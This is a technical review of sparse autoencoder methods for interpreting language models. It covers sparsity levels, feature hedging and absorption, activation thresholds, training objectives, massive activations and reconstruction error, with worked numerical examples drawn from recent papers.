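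Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B at a range of L0 values. They separately measured quality with sparse probing, which restricts a probe to a small number of latents, on more than 100 tasks. In layer 5, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked just before that rise. Layer 12 gave a similar result, with a best L0 of around 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

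The best L0 depends on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary, so an SAE with an L0 below 100 isn't necessarily badly mixed, and a figure from Gemma-2-2B can't settle whether 50 or 100 is too low for the Qwen-Scope SAEs. The diagnostic, c_dec, is also imprecise. In layer 5, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, and its minimum was somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, alongside probing where labeled data exist. However, good probing performance is only weak evidence about how well an SAE will work for steering.

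A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, most decoder directions had even smaller projections onto typical activations than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group had very large projections. JumpReLU SAEs degraded less than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps because they learn a threshold for each latent. In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU SAEs also reached an L0 close to the true value across a wide range of penalty weights.

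### Narrow dictionaries and Matryoshka SAEs

Latents also mix features when the dictionary has too few of them, even if L0 is suitable. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They trained an SAE with a single latent on data where f₀ occurred only with f₁, in a fifth of the inputs containing f₁. The latent's f₀ component was about a quarter as large as its f₁ component. An L1 penalty didn't help, because the f₀ component never activated the latent on additional inputs.

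An SAE latent is hedging when it carries part of a feature that has no latent of its own. One test for hedging in language models added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training, alongside a copy with no additions. If a new latent took over a feature, any part of that feature in the old latents' decoder directions should disappear. The test therefore measured how much of the change in the old decoder directions lay along the new ones, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. L0 mattered much less than dictionary size in this test, although BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 did show more hedging.

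One case study added a single latent, which responded to links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The existing latent that changed most in the opposite direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Before the addition, steering with the "rel" latent would also have pushed the model toward stylesheets.

The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. Some hedging remained even at that L0. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

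Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption. They order the latents and train several nested groups at once, such as the first 128 and the first 512, requiring each group to reconstruct x by itself. The early latents therefore have to cover general concepts without gaps. But a group of 128 latents is in effect a very narrow SAE, so Matryoshka training makes hedging worse. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by giving the smaller groups less weight. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each group's loss at about 0.75 times that of the next larger group improved sparse probing and one test of targeted ablation. On a second ablation test, similar to the one with professors and nurses, higher weights on the small groups worked better. Chanin and colleagues could not explain why the two results differed.

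Despite the hedging, Matryoshka SAEs do well in a larger artificial test. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, with correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. They scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which penalizes both false and missed activations. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and their directions were closest to those of the true features, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but learned poor features. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if SAEs were exploiting the correlations by mixing features.

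*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) reports an even larger gap on its own artificial data. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

### Whether language models have a true L0

The case against low L0 rests mostly on toy models in which features are linear and nearly perpendicular, and a definite number of them are active on each input. These assumptions favor SAEs, so failures in the toy models are evidence against SAEs in general. But the assumptions also determine what counts as an error. In the toy models, a latent for one feature is wrong if it overlaps substantially with another, but that overlap is correct if the two features overlap in the language model.

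Kozlowski and Boutyline found substantial overlap between feature directions without using an SAE in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026). They built 32 directions in Llama models from pairs of antonyms, such as beautiful and ugly. If the directions had been perpendicular, any three components would have explained about 9% of their variance. The top three explained more than 45% in a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Steering a word along one direction also changed the model's ratings of that word on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the directions. For example, steering "piano" toward beautiful would also tend to make the model rate it as softer. Each direction could itself be a mixture of simpler features, so the result doesn't prove that the simplest features overlap.

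Storing correlated features along similar directions can also help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of text. Related words ended up with overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". This was more common when the compression was severe or when training penalized large weights, as language model training usually does. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, by contrast, the overlap between directions is unrelated to which features occur together.

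A latent along f₁ + 0.3f₀ could therefore accurately describe the model. Retraining the SAE at a higher L0, or with more latents, gives some evidence of whether it does. If the f₀ component shrinks, it probably came from the SAE. If it persists, the model may store the features that way, in which case steering with f₁ will move f₀ however good the SAE is.

Some behaviors may not suit any small L0. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyzes a case in which reasoning appears partly along one stable direction and partly as variation spread over many others. All the directions are perpendicular, and a perfect dictionary has one latent for each. Suppose the stable part has strength 1 and the variation has the same total size, spread evenly over 100 directions, so that each has a typical strength of 0.1. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 sets anything below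 0.2 to zero, so it keeps the stable direction and discards nearly everything else. Ablating the surviving latent would remove something that accompanies reasoning but leave most of the variation in place.

Even where features are linear, the best L0 can depend on the use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained five SAE designs on artificial data with L0 between 15 and 45. For four of them, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, while the match between decoder directions and true features stayed level or improved slightly. A lower L0 was therefore better for detecting when a feature was present, but not for finding its direction. Steering by addition needs only the direction, whereas zero-ablation also depends on detecting when the feature is present.

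The number of active features probably also varies within a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) estimated how many independent dimensions the activations of two language models occupy at each token position. The number rose steadily through the text, but standard SAEs are designed as if sparsity were the same at every position. A TopK SAE could therefore activate enough latents at the start of a document and too few at the end. Since every token shares the same dictionary, any mixing that training introduces to cope with late tokens would also affect edits made on early ones.

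## Choosing the threshold for activation

L0 is only the average number of latents active per token. Which latents are active on a particular token depends on the SAE's activation rule, which can leave a latent at zero even when its feature is present. Zero-ablating that latent then subtracts nothing, and the result looks the same as if the model didn't use the feature.

### Four activation rules

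A latent's score is the encoder's value before the nonlinearity, wᵢ · (x − b) + βᵢ. The rules differ in which scores they keep:

| Rule | Active latents |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with a score above 0 |
| JumpReLU | Those with a score above their own learned threshold θᵢ |
| TopK | The k with the highest scores on the token |
| BatchTopK, during training | The nk highest scores across a batch of n tokens |
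| BatchTopK, after training | Those with a score above one threshold that all latents share |

Under every rule, an active latent's activation equals its score. JumpReLU can therefore remove weak scores without lowering the others, which a ReLU SAE's bias cannot do. *AbsTopK* derives all three basic rules from the same sparse coding problem. An L1 penalty gives ReLU with a constant subtracted, a penalty on the number of active latents gives JumpReLU, and a fixed limit on that number gives TopK.

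A JumpReLU threshold is hard to train because moving it slightly usually changes nothing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate a gradient from the scores that fall in a narrow band around the threshold. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a band only 0.001 wide, so very few of a latent's scores affect its threshold.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the batch rule so that complex tokens could have more latents than simple ones. Their SAE activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. During training, however, a latent's activation on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switched to a fixed threshold after training, estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many batches.

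It is hard to judge how strict an SAE is from its threshold value alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the shared BatchTopK threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected. JumpReLU thresholds rose with L0, perhaps because the encoder biases were rising too.

### Features just below the cutoff

Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and a decoder direction of length 1, and its score equals the feature's strength. Its average activation over all tokens is 0.3.

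| Feature's strength | Activation | Strength after zero-ablation | Strength after mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The feature has similar strength on both inputs, but zero-ablation removes none of it from the first and all of it from the second. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the concept only on the second input. Mean-ablation is worse on the first input, because it adds the average to a feature that is already there. Directional ablation would remove the 0.9 from the first input, since it doesn't depend on the latent's activation.

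In a TopK SAE, the cutoff also depends on the other latents' scores on the same token. With k = 2 and scores of 5, 4 and 3.9, the third latent's activation is 0, even though its score is almost as high as the second's. On another token with scores of 3, 1 and 0.5, a latent with a score of 1 is active. Ablating the third latent on the first token has no effect because two other latents scored higher, so the result doesn't show how the model uses the third feature.

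The effect of the edit also depends on when the latent is zeroed. If a researcher's code sets the first latent's score of 5 to zero before the SAE selects its top two latents, the third latent is selected instead. The edit then removes the first latent's contribution but also adds 3.9 times the third latent's direction. Zeroing the activation after the selection avoids this.

### Converting a TopK dictionary to a fixed threshold

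Some researchers train an SAE with TopK and then run it with a fixed threshold, so that the number of active latents can vary. *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, converts its SAEs this way. The SAEBench benchmark supplies a threshold with each of its TopK SAEs. This threshold is the average, over many tokens, of the k-th highest score (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, 2026).

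For the two tokens above, the second-highest scores are 4 and 1, so the threshold would be 2.5:

| Token | Scores | Kept with k = 2 | Kept above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3.9 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3.9 |
| B | 3, 1, 0.5 | 3, 1 | 3 |

L0 is 2 before and after the conversion, but ablating the third latent on token A now has an effect, and ablating the second latent on token B no longer does. Two researchers could download the same SAE, report the same L0 and get opposite results from the same ablations.

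Gao and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training and measured reconstruction error. The threshold did as well as TopK when it gave an L0 below the training value, but worse when it gave a higher one. Training with two values of k at once, such as k and 4k, almost eliminated the difference. Equal reconstruction error doesn't guarantee equal ablation results, though, because the effect of ablating a latent depends on whether that latent is active.

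A collection's label may not show that its SAEs were converted after training. For example, He and colleagues list Llama Scope as TopK in their comparison of public SAEs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives this conversion as one possible reason why ablation results differ between SAE families.

### Feature absorption

A latent can also be zero because its encoder has learned to exclude certain inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a latent for words starting with "s" that misses "short". The paper calls this problem feature absorption and traces it to hierarchies, in which a specific feature occurs only when a more general one does.

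Let f₁ stand for "starts with S" and f₂ for "short", with perpendicular directions and strength 1. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each, and both are active on "short". But the SAE can also give the second latent the decoder direction f₁ + f₂ and the first latent the encoder vector f₁ − f₂. On "short", the first latent's score is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the second latent supplies both features. After rescaling every decoder direction to length 1, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

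| | One latent per feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Latents active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Latents active on other S words | 1 | 1 |

Absorption therefore lowers both an L1 penalty and a penalty on the number of active latents, without making reconstruction worse. In a TopK SAE, it frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the second latent takes over more of f₁. Their proof lets that latent's decoder direction grow longer, which would reduce the penalty by itself, but the penalty still falls when all decoder directions have length 1.

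They confirmed the effect by training an L1 SAE with four latents on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbing dictionary when one feature occurred only together with a more common one.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, its latent stayed weakly active alongside the specific one, at 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred by itself 5% of the time, the general latent activated at 0.67 on inputs with both features. In either case, ablating the general latent would have a misleadingly small effect.

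### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a word's first letter, a concept with known correct answers. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the pattern for a new word. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token, then compared each probe with the SAE latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2.

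No SAE matched the probes. In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 detected words starting with S fairly well (F1 of 0.81) but was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, its activation on "short" was about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it contributed about as much to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 usually does.

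Ablating latent 1085 on "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information, even though ablating the "starts with S" latent would have suggested it was not.

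They measured how often this happens in four steps:

1. Use sparse probing to find the main latent or latents for each letter.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are inactive.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each of the other latents on those tokens.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect clearly exceeds the runner-up and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction.

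The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The metric also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for other models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. First-letter latents in sparser SAEs tended to have few false activations but many missed ones. In the first half of the model, first-letter latents had the best F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50, far below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for sparse probing. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from their figures because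 the results varied by letter.

### Absorption in later designs

Matryoshka SAEs target absorption directly but make hedging worse. Changing only the activation rule seems to help very little. *AbsTopK* compares three rules on a version of the first-letter test in eight layers across four language models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the best and worst rules never differed by more than 0.07. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still lists absorption among the limitations of current SAEs.

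The word also has a second meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for specific features that collapse into one general latent, such as apple, banana and pear into fruit. Suppose k fruits are active, each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost kλ. A single fruit latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

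λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With two fruits and α = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5. In simulations, this formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. Ablating such a latent would remove "fruit" but leave the differences between fruits in the model. Under absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, ablating the general latent leaves the general feature in place on some words.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

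Researchers often decide that an SAE has found a feature by comparing directions. Bal tested whether a close match also means that the latent responds to the feature, using the 22 well-represented features of the toy network from the refit test. Bal trained a good TopK SAE with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign.

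Bal then presented each feature alone on 500 inputs and measured the fired fraction, the share of those inputs on which the matching latent was active. A fired fraction of 0 means that zero-ablation cannot have any effect. A re-run with deterministic training gave these results:

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered features whose latent never fired | 2 | 3 |
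| Cosines of those matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |

The counts for the poor SAE deserve less weight. In Bal's original experiments, SAEs with k = 13 recovered only about 11% of the features, with little variation between seeds, compared with 82% in the re-run. Bal attributes the changed counts to training having reached different weights. The abstract's much higher figure, that up to 77% of recovered features are inert, is misleading because it comes from an original run in which 17 of 22 matching latents never fired, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the 0.90 bar.

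All five failures in the table have the same cause. The toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one axis, so only the sign distinguishes them. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine similarity of −0.9998. In the good SAE, the best match for both was latent 78, which points along feature 1. It fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8.

Let latent 78 have direction d. When feature 8 is present with strength 1, x is roughly −d, so the latent's score is about −1 and its activation is 0. Zero-ablating the latent therefore leaves x unchanged. Steering by addition still works, because adding −5d raises feature 8 by 5. Bal found that steering latent 78 in the negative direction raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. A researcher who ignored the sign would add +5d and push the model away from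 feature 8.

Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for each shared axis, but does not report whether a second latent pointing the other way fired for feature 8. The SAE had 128 latents for 22 features, so it had room for one. Because the matching ignored signs, it would have missed a second latent with a slightly lower cosine. If such a latent exists, the SAE represents feature 8 and the ablation tested the wrong latent.

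A latent can also fail to fire because TopK keeps selecting other latents instead, as happened to the one with a score of 3.9. One such latent in the poor SAE was so close to the cutoff that rounding differences between Windows and Linux made it count as a fourth failure only on Windows.

The fired fraction takes little computation, since it only requires running the encoder on inputs known to contain the feature. Any report that an ablation had no effect should include it. But a high fired fraction doesn't show that the latent is specific to the feature, because the latent could fire on every input.

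Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2-small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The direction for each concept was the difference between the average activations on the two sets. Only 7 concepts had a matching latent, even with the matching threshold lowered to a cosine of 0.5, and 1 of the 7 latents never fired. With so few cases, the true share of matching latents that never fire could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. The concept directions are doubtful too, since a single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The audit shows that the problem can occur in a real SAE, but not how common it is.

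### Allowing negative activations

*AbsTopK* proposes keeping the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. Given scores of 5, −4 and 3.9 and k = 2, TopK keeps 5 and 3.9, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. With this rule, latent 78 would have an activation of about −1 instead of 0 on an input with feature 8, provided it was among the top k. Zero-ablation would then subtract −d and remove the feature.

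The motivation for AbsTopK is that many concepts come in opposites, such as male and female, which an ordinary SAE has to split between two latents. In one of the paper's examples, a single AbsTopK latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". AbsTopK also did better than TopK and JumpReLU in all eight layers on a test that includes the task with professors and nurses. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, for instance, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.26 for TopK and 0.28 for JumpReLU. This may be because one ablation can remove both ends of a gender axis. Results on the other tests were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests, and TopK was sometimes best. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar idea to JumpReLU, with thresholds for both positive and negative scores.

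However, two features on the same axis can be unrelated in meaning, as features 1 and 8 are in Bal's network. They share an axis only because the network has more features than dimensions. An AbsTopK latent on that axis would respond to both, so a researcher who labeled it from its highest activations would miss feature 8. Each sign therefore needs its own label and fired-fraction check.

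## Choosing what to reconstruct and handling the error

Whatever its activation rule, an SAE leaves out part of x, and the training objective determines which part. Most SAEs minimize squared error, which favors the parts of x that vary most, even if the model's output doesn't depend on them.

Suppose a layer's activation x varies along two perpendicular directions, with variance 100 along u and 1 along v, and the output depends only on v. If only one latent is available, minimizing squared error places it on u. This leaves 1/101 of the variance unexplained, or about 1%, but captures none of the behavior. A latent on v would reproduce the output exactly, even though it would leave 99% of the variance unexplained. Ablating the latent on u has no effect, because v is in the error term, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that this layer plays no part in the behavior.

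The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a poor measure of which information an SAE has kept. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 while each preserves information the other loses. Deshpande then added a loss term that compares linear probes fitted to the original activations with probes fitted to their reconstructions. On GPT-2-small, this reduced the disagreement between the probes by about 11% without making reconstruction worse. However, the model's later layers can't adapt to the reconstruction as a probe can, and the new SAEs did worse than standard ones on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name.

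### Training on the model's output

An SAE can also learn from the output directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, ran a frozen GPT-2-small on an SAE's reconstructions. They trained the SAE to minimize the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the resulting predictions and the original ones. They compared this end-to-end SAE with a standard one and with a version that also penalized squared error at later layers. All three had an L1 penalty. At layer 6, these SAEs raised the language model's loss by similar amounts:

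| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 60% fewer active latents than the standard one but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Braun and colleagues also found a direction, similar to u, that had little effect on the output. The standard SAE represented this direction faithfully, but the SAE trained with both output and later-layer terms did not.

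The KL objective allows shortcuts because it constrains only the output. Suppose the output is the sum of the components along v and a third direction, w, but the component along w is always zero in real activations. An SAE latent could detect v with its encoder and write w with its decoder. The output would still be correct, so the KL divergence would be zero. Ablating the latent wouldn't reveal the shortcut either. If the component along v is 1, zero-ablating the latent while keeping the error term leaves that component at 1 and sets the component along w to −1. The output falls to 0, as it would if the researcher had removed v. Squared error at this layer would reveal the shortcut, because the reconstruction lacks v and contains a false w.

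Braun and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts. The end-to-end SAE's reconstructions produced later activations far from the originals, even though the final predictions were similar. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different seeds also learned quite different latents. Penalizing squared error at later layers largely fixed both problems.

Training an SAE on the model's output doesn't necessarily produce better steering directions. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added the decoder directions of inactive latents to activations in layer 6. At similar L0, the directions from the purely end-to-end SAE changed the model's predictions least. They suspect this is because these directions are spread more evenly through activation space, but caution that matching the SAEs on L0 may not be a fair comparison.

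Training on squared error first and adding a loss on the model's output only at the end takes less compute. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) fine-tuned SAEs on equally weighted squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million training tokens. This removed 20% to 50% of the increase in the model's loss caused by inserting the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat training on both terms throughout, except in the sparsest SAE (k = 20). Other small corrections, such as adding an adapter after the SAE, gave overlapping gains, so Karvonen infers that they all repair the same easily corrected error.

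The benefits for interventions were less consistent. In ReLU SAEs, the fine-tuning improved scores on a test of selective edits to facts, such as changing a city's country but not its language. It lowered scores on removing a misleading cue by ablation, as in the task with professors and nurses. A smaller increase in the model's loss therefore doesn't guarantee better ablations. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to fit a finished SAE, but interventions would then test the adjusted model rather than the original.

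### Massive activations

Many language models have a direction like u. For a few tokens, often including the first in a text, a few entries of x are enormous. These massive activations help the model direct attention to those tokens. They also place most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the consequences in ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on a middle layer of each, usually with five seeds.

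In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.89% of the variance was along PC1. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions combined. Since those directions held only 0.11% of the total, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 0.11% × 33%, or 0.04%. The SAEs therefore appeared to explain 99.96% of the variance.

Massive activations also distorted the ranking of latents by importance. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one from the reconstruction. They counted a latent as reproducible if an SAE trained with another seed had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the latent's own was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, only about 3 of the 50 most important latents were reproducible, compared with about 23 of 50 chosen at random.

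This happens because an SAE can reconstruct the PC1 component in many ways. Let p be the PC1 direction and q a direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can reconstruct 12p with one latent along p, or with two latents along 0.6p + 0.8q and 0.6p − 0.8q, each with activation 10. In the second case, the q components cancel. Ablating the second of these two latents leaves 6p + 8q, and the 8q was never in x. Keeping the error term doesn't help, because the error was zero before the ablation.

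The damage seems to come mostly from this broken cancellation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole contribution.

A TopK SAE has no reason to prefer the single latent if it has active latents to spare. An L1 penalty does favor it, because the pair's activations sum to 20 and the single latent's activation is only 12. Delisle and Tan compared five SAE objectives, using JumpReLU thresholds set on a schedule instead of learned. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that were reproducible:

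| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

Gemma-2-2B was much less affected, probably because PC1 accounts for only 78% of its variance. The Gated result for Qwen includes one failed training run. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the reproducible share from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. So the L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, can also make the directions less arbitrary. But most of the top 50 latents still partly overlapped with PC1, so latents can be reproducible without being clean.

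Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to bypass PC1. They subtract x's component along PC1, train the SAE on the rest, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the reproducible share of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In a ten-seed experiment on GPT-2, the median number of latents that partly overlapped with PC1 fell from 65 to 0. The bypass also reduced the error outside PC1 in every model, by 34% in Qwen and by less than 5% in the others.

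Some of that gain came from the extra number that stores the PC1 component. When Delisle and Tan reduced k to 63 to compensate, three models kept 68% to 80% of the improvement and Qwen kept nearly all of it.

The effect depends on which direction is bypassed. Delisle and Tan tested this with crosscoders, which use one set of latents to reconstruct two sets of activations. Bypassing PC1 raised the reproducible share of the top 50 latents from about 3% to between 83% and 93%, while bypassing a random direction left it at 1% to 3%. In the language-model SAEs, though, bypassing PC1 mainly changed which latents ranked highest. Reproducibility across the whole dictionary barely changed, staying between 44% and 68%.

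Researchers using an existing SAE can exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. Delisle and Tan tested this by choosing five latents from the top 50 and copying their activations from another sentence to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, the edit never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 32% of the time with the filtered ranking and 37.5% with a bypass SAE. In Qwen, it worked only 4% of the time with the filtered ranking and 2% with the bypass SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 64% of the time with all three methods.

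Total FVU understates the error outside PC1 more for some public SAEs than for others. In Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside PC1 is typically about twice the total FVU, while in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope the two are usually almost equal. The Qwen Team trained the Qwen-Scope SAEs without the most extreme activations. These SAEs work normally on ordinary tokens, but at one early layer their total error across all tokens exceeded the total variance. Replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions at every token could therefore corrupt the tokens that many later tokens attend to.

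### What the error term contains

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation x with its SAE reconstruction x̂ changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving x the same distance in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this result but showed that it depended on how the random direction was chosen. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction doesn't reflect this. When Lee and Heimersheim instead took the direction from the difference between two unrelated activations, the change in predictions was generally close to the change from using x̂, although the comparison varied by layer.

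*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions mostly behave like real activations. The experiment moved one activation toward another in small steps and recorded where the model's response changed most steeply. The steepest change came around step 41 when the target was a real activation or its reconstruction, and around step 52 when it was random.

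The error is still a problem, because it contains information the model uses. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the error vector from x. Across Gemma 2 SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. Shrinkage did not account for most of that explained variance, but missing features could, since a feature's component along a fixed direction is a linear function of x. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error, the part that the map could not predict was harder to reconstruct and gave less interpretable latents. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

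Larger dictionaries mainly reduced the predictable part of the error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the unpredictable part stayed about the same across dictionary sizes at a fixed L0. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found a similar pattern with narrower training data. SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller errors than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, and a linear map predicted less of the remaining error.

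More recent SAEs still have reconstruction errors. Even with the PC1 bypass, Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 11% to 28% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. But Karvonen found that brief fine-tuning can remove a substantial part of the damage to predictions.

### Keeping or dropping the error term

Subtracting a latent's contribution from x keeps the error term. Researchers can instead subtract it from the reconstruction, which drops the error term:

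x̂′ = x̂ − zᵢdᵢ

The two edits subtract the same vector but need different baselines. A logit is the model's score for a token before conversion to a probability. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 5 in the original model, 4 when the model runs on the reconstruction, and 3 when the researcher also ablates a latent in that reconstruction. The ablation lowers the logit by 4 − 3 = 1. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the original model gives 5 − 3 = 2, because that difference also includes the effect of losing the error term.

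The wrong baseline adds that extra 1 to every latent's measured effect, even for inactive latents whose ablation does nothing. Two latents with effects of 1 and 0.1 would appear to have effects of 2 and 1.1, so a tenfold difference would look less than twofold. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the unedited reconstruction as its baseline for this reason, and Delisle and Tan do the same in their importance ranking. When the error term is kept, the right baseline is the original model, with its logit of 5.

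Keeping the error and dropping it can give different results even with the right baselines, because the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron subtracts 2 from the strength along some direction and outputs the result, or zero if it is negative. The strength is 3 in x and 2 in x̂, and the latent contributes 1. If we keep the error, ablating the latent lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0. If we drop it, the output is 0 both before and after ablation, so the latent appears to have no effect.

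Guo and colleagues give a formula that helps explain the difference. For a small edit Δ, the change in the output F is approximately

Δ · ∇F(x)

where the gradient ∇F(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each number in x. With the error kept, the SAE affects only Δ, and the sensitivity is that of the original model at its real activation. Dropping the error moves the starting point to x̂, where the sensitivity may be different.

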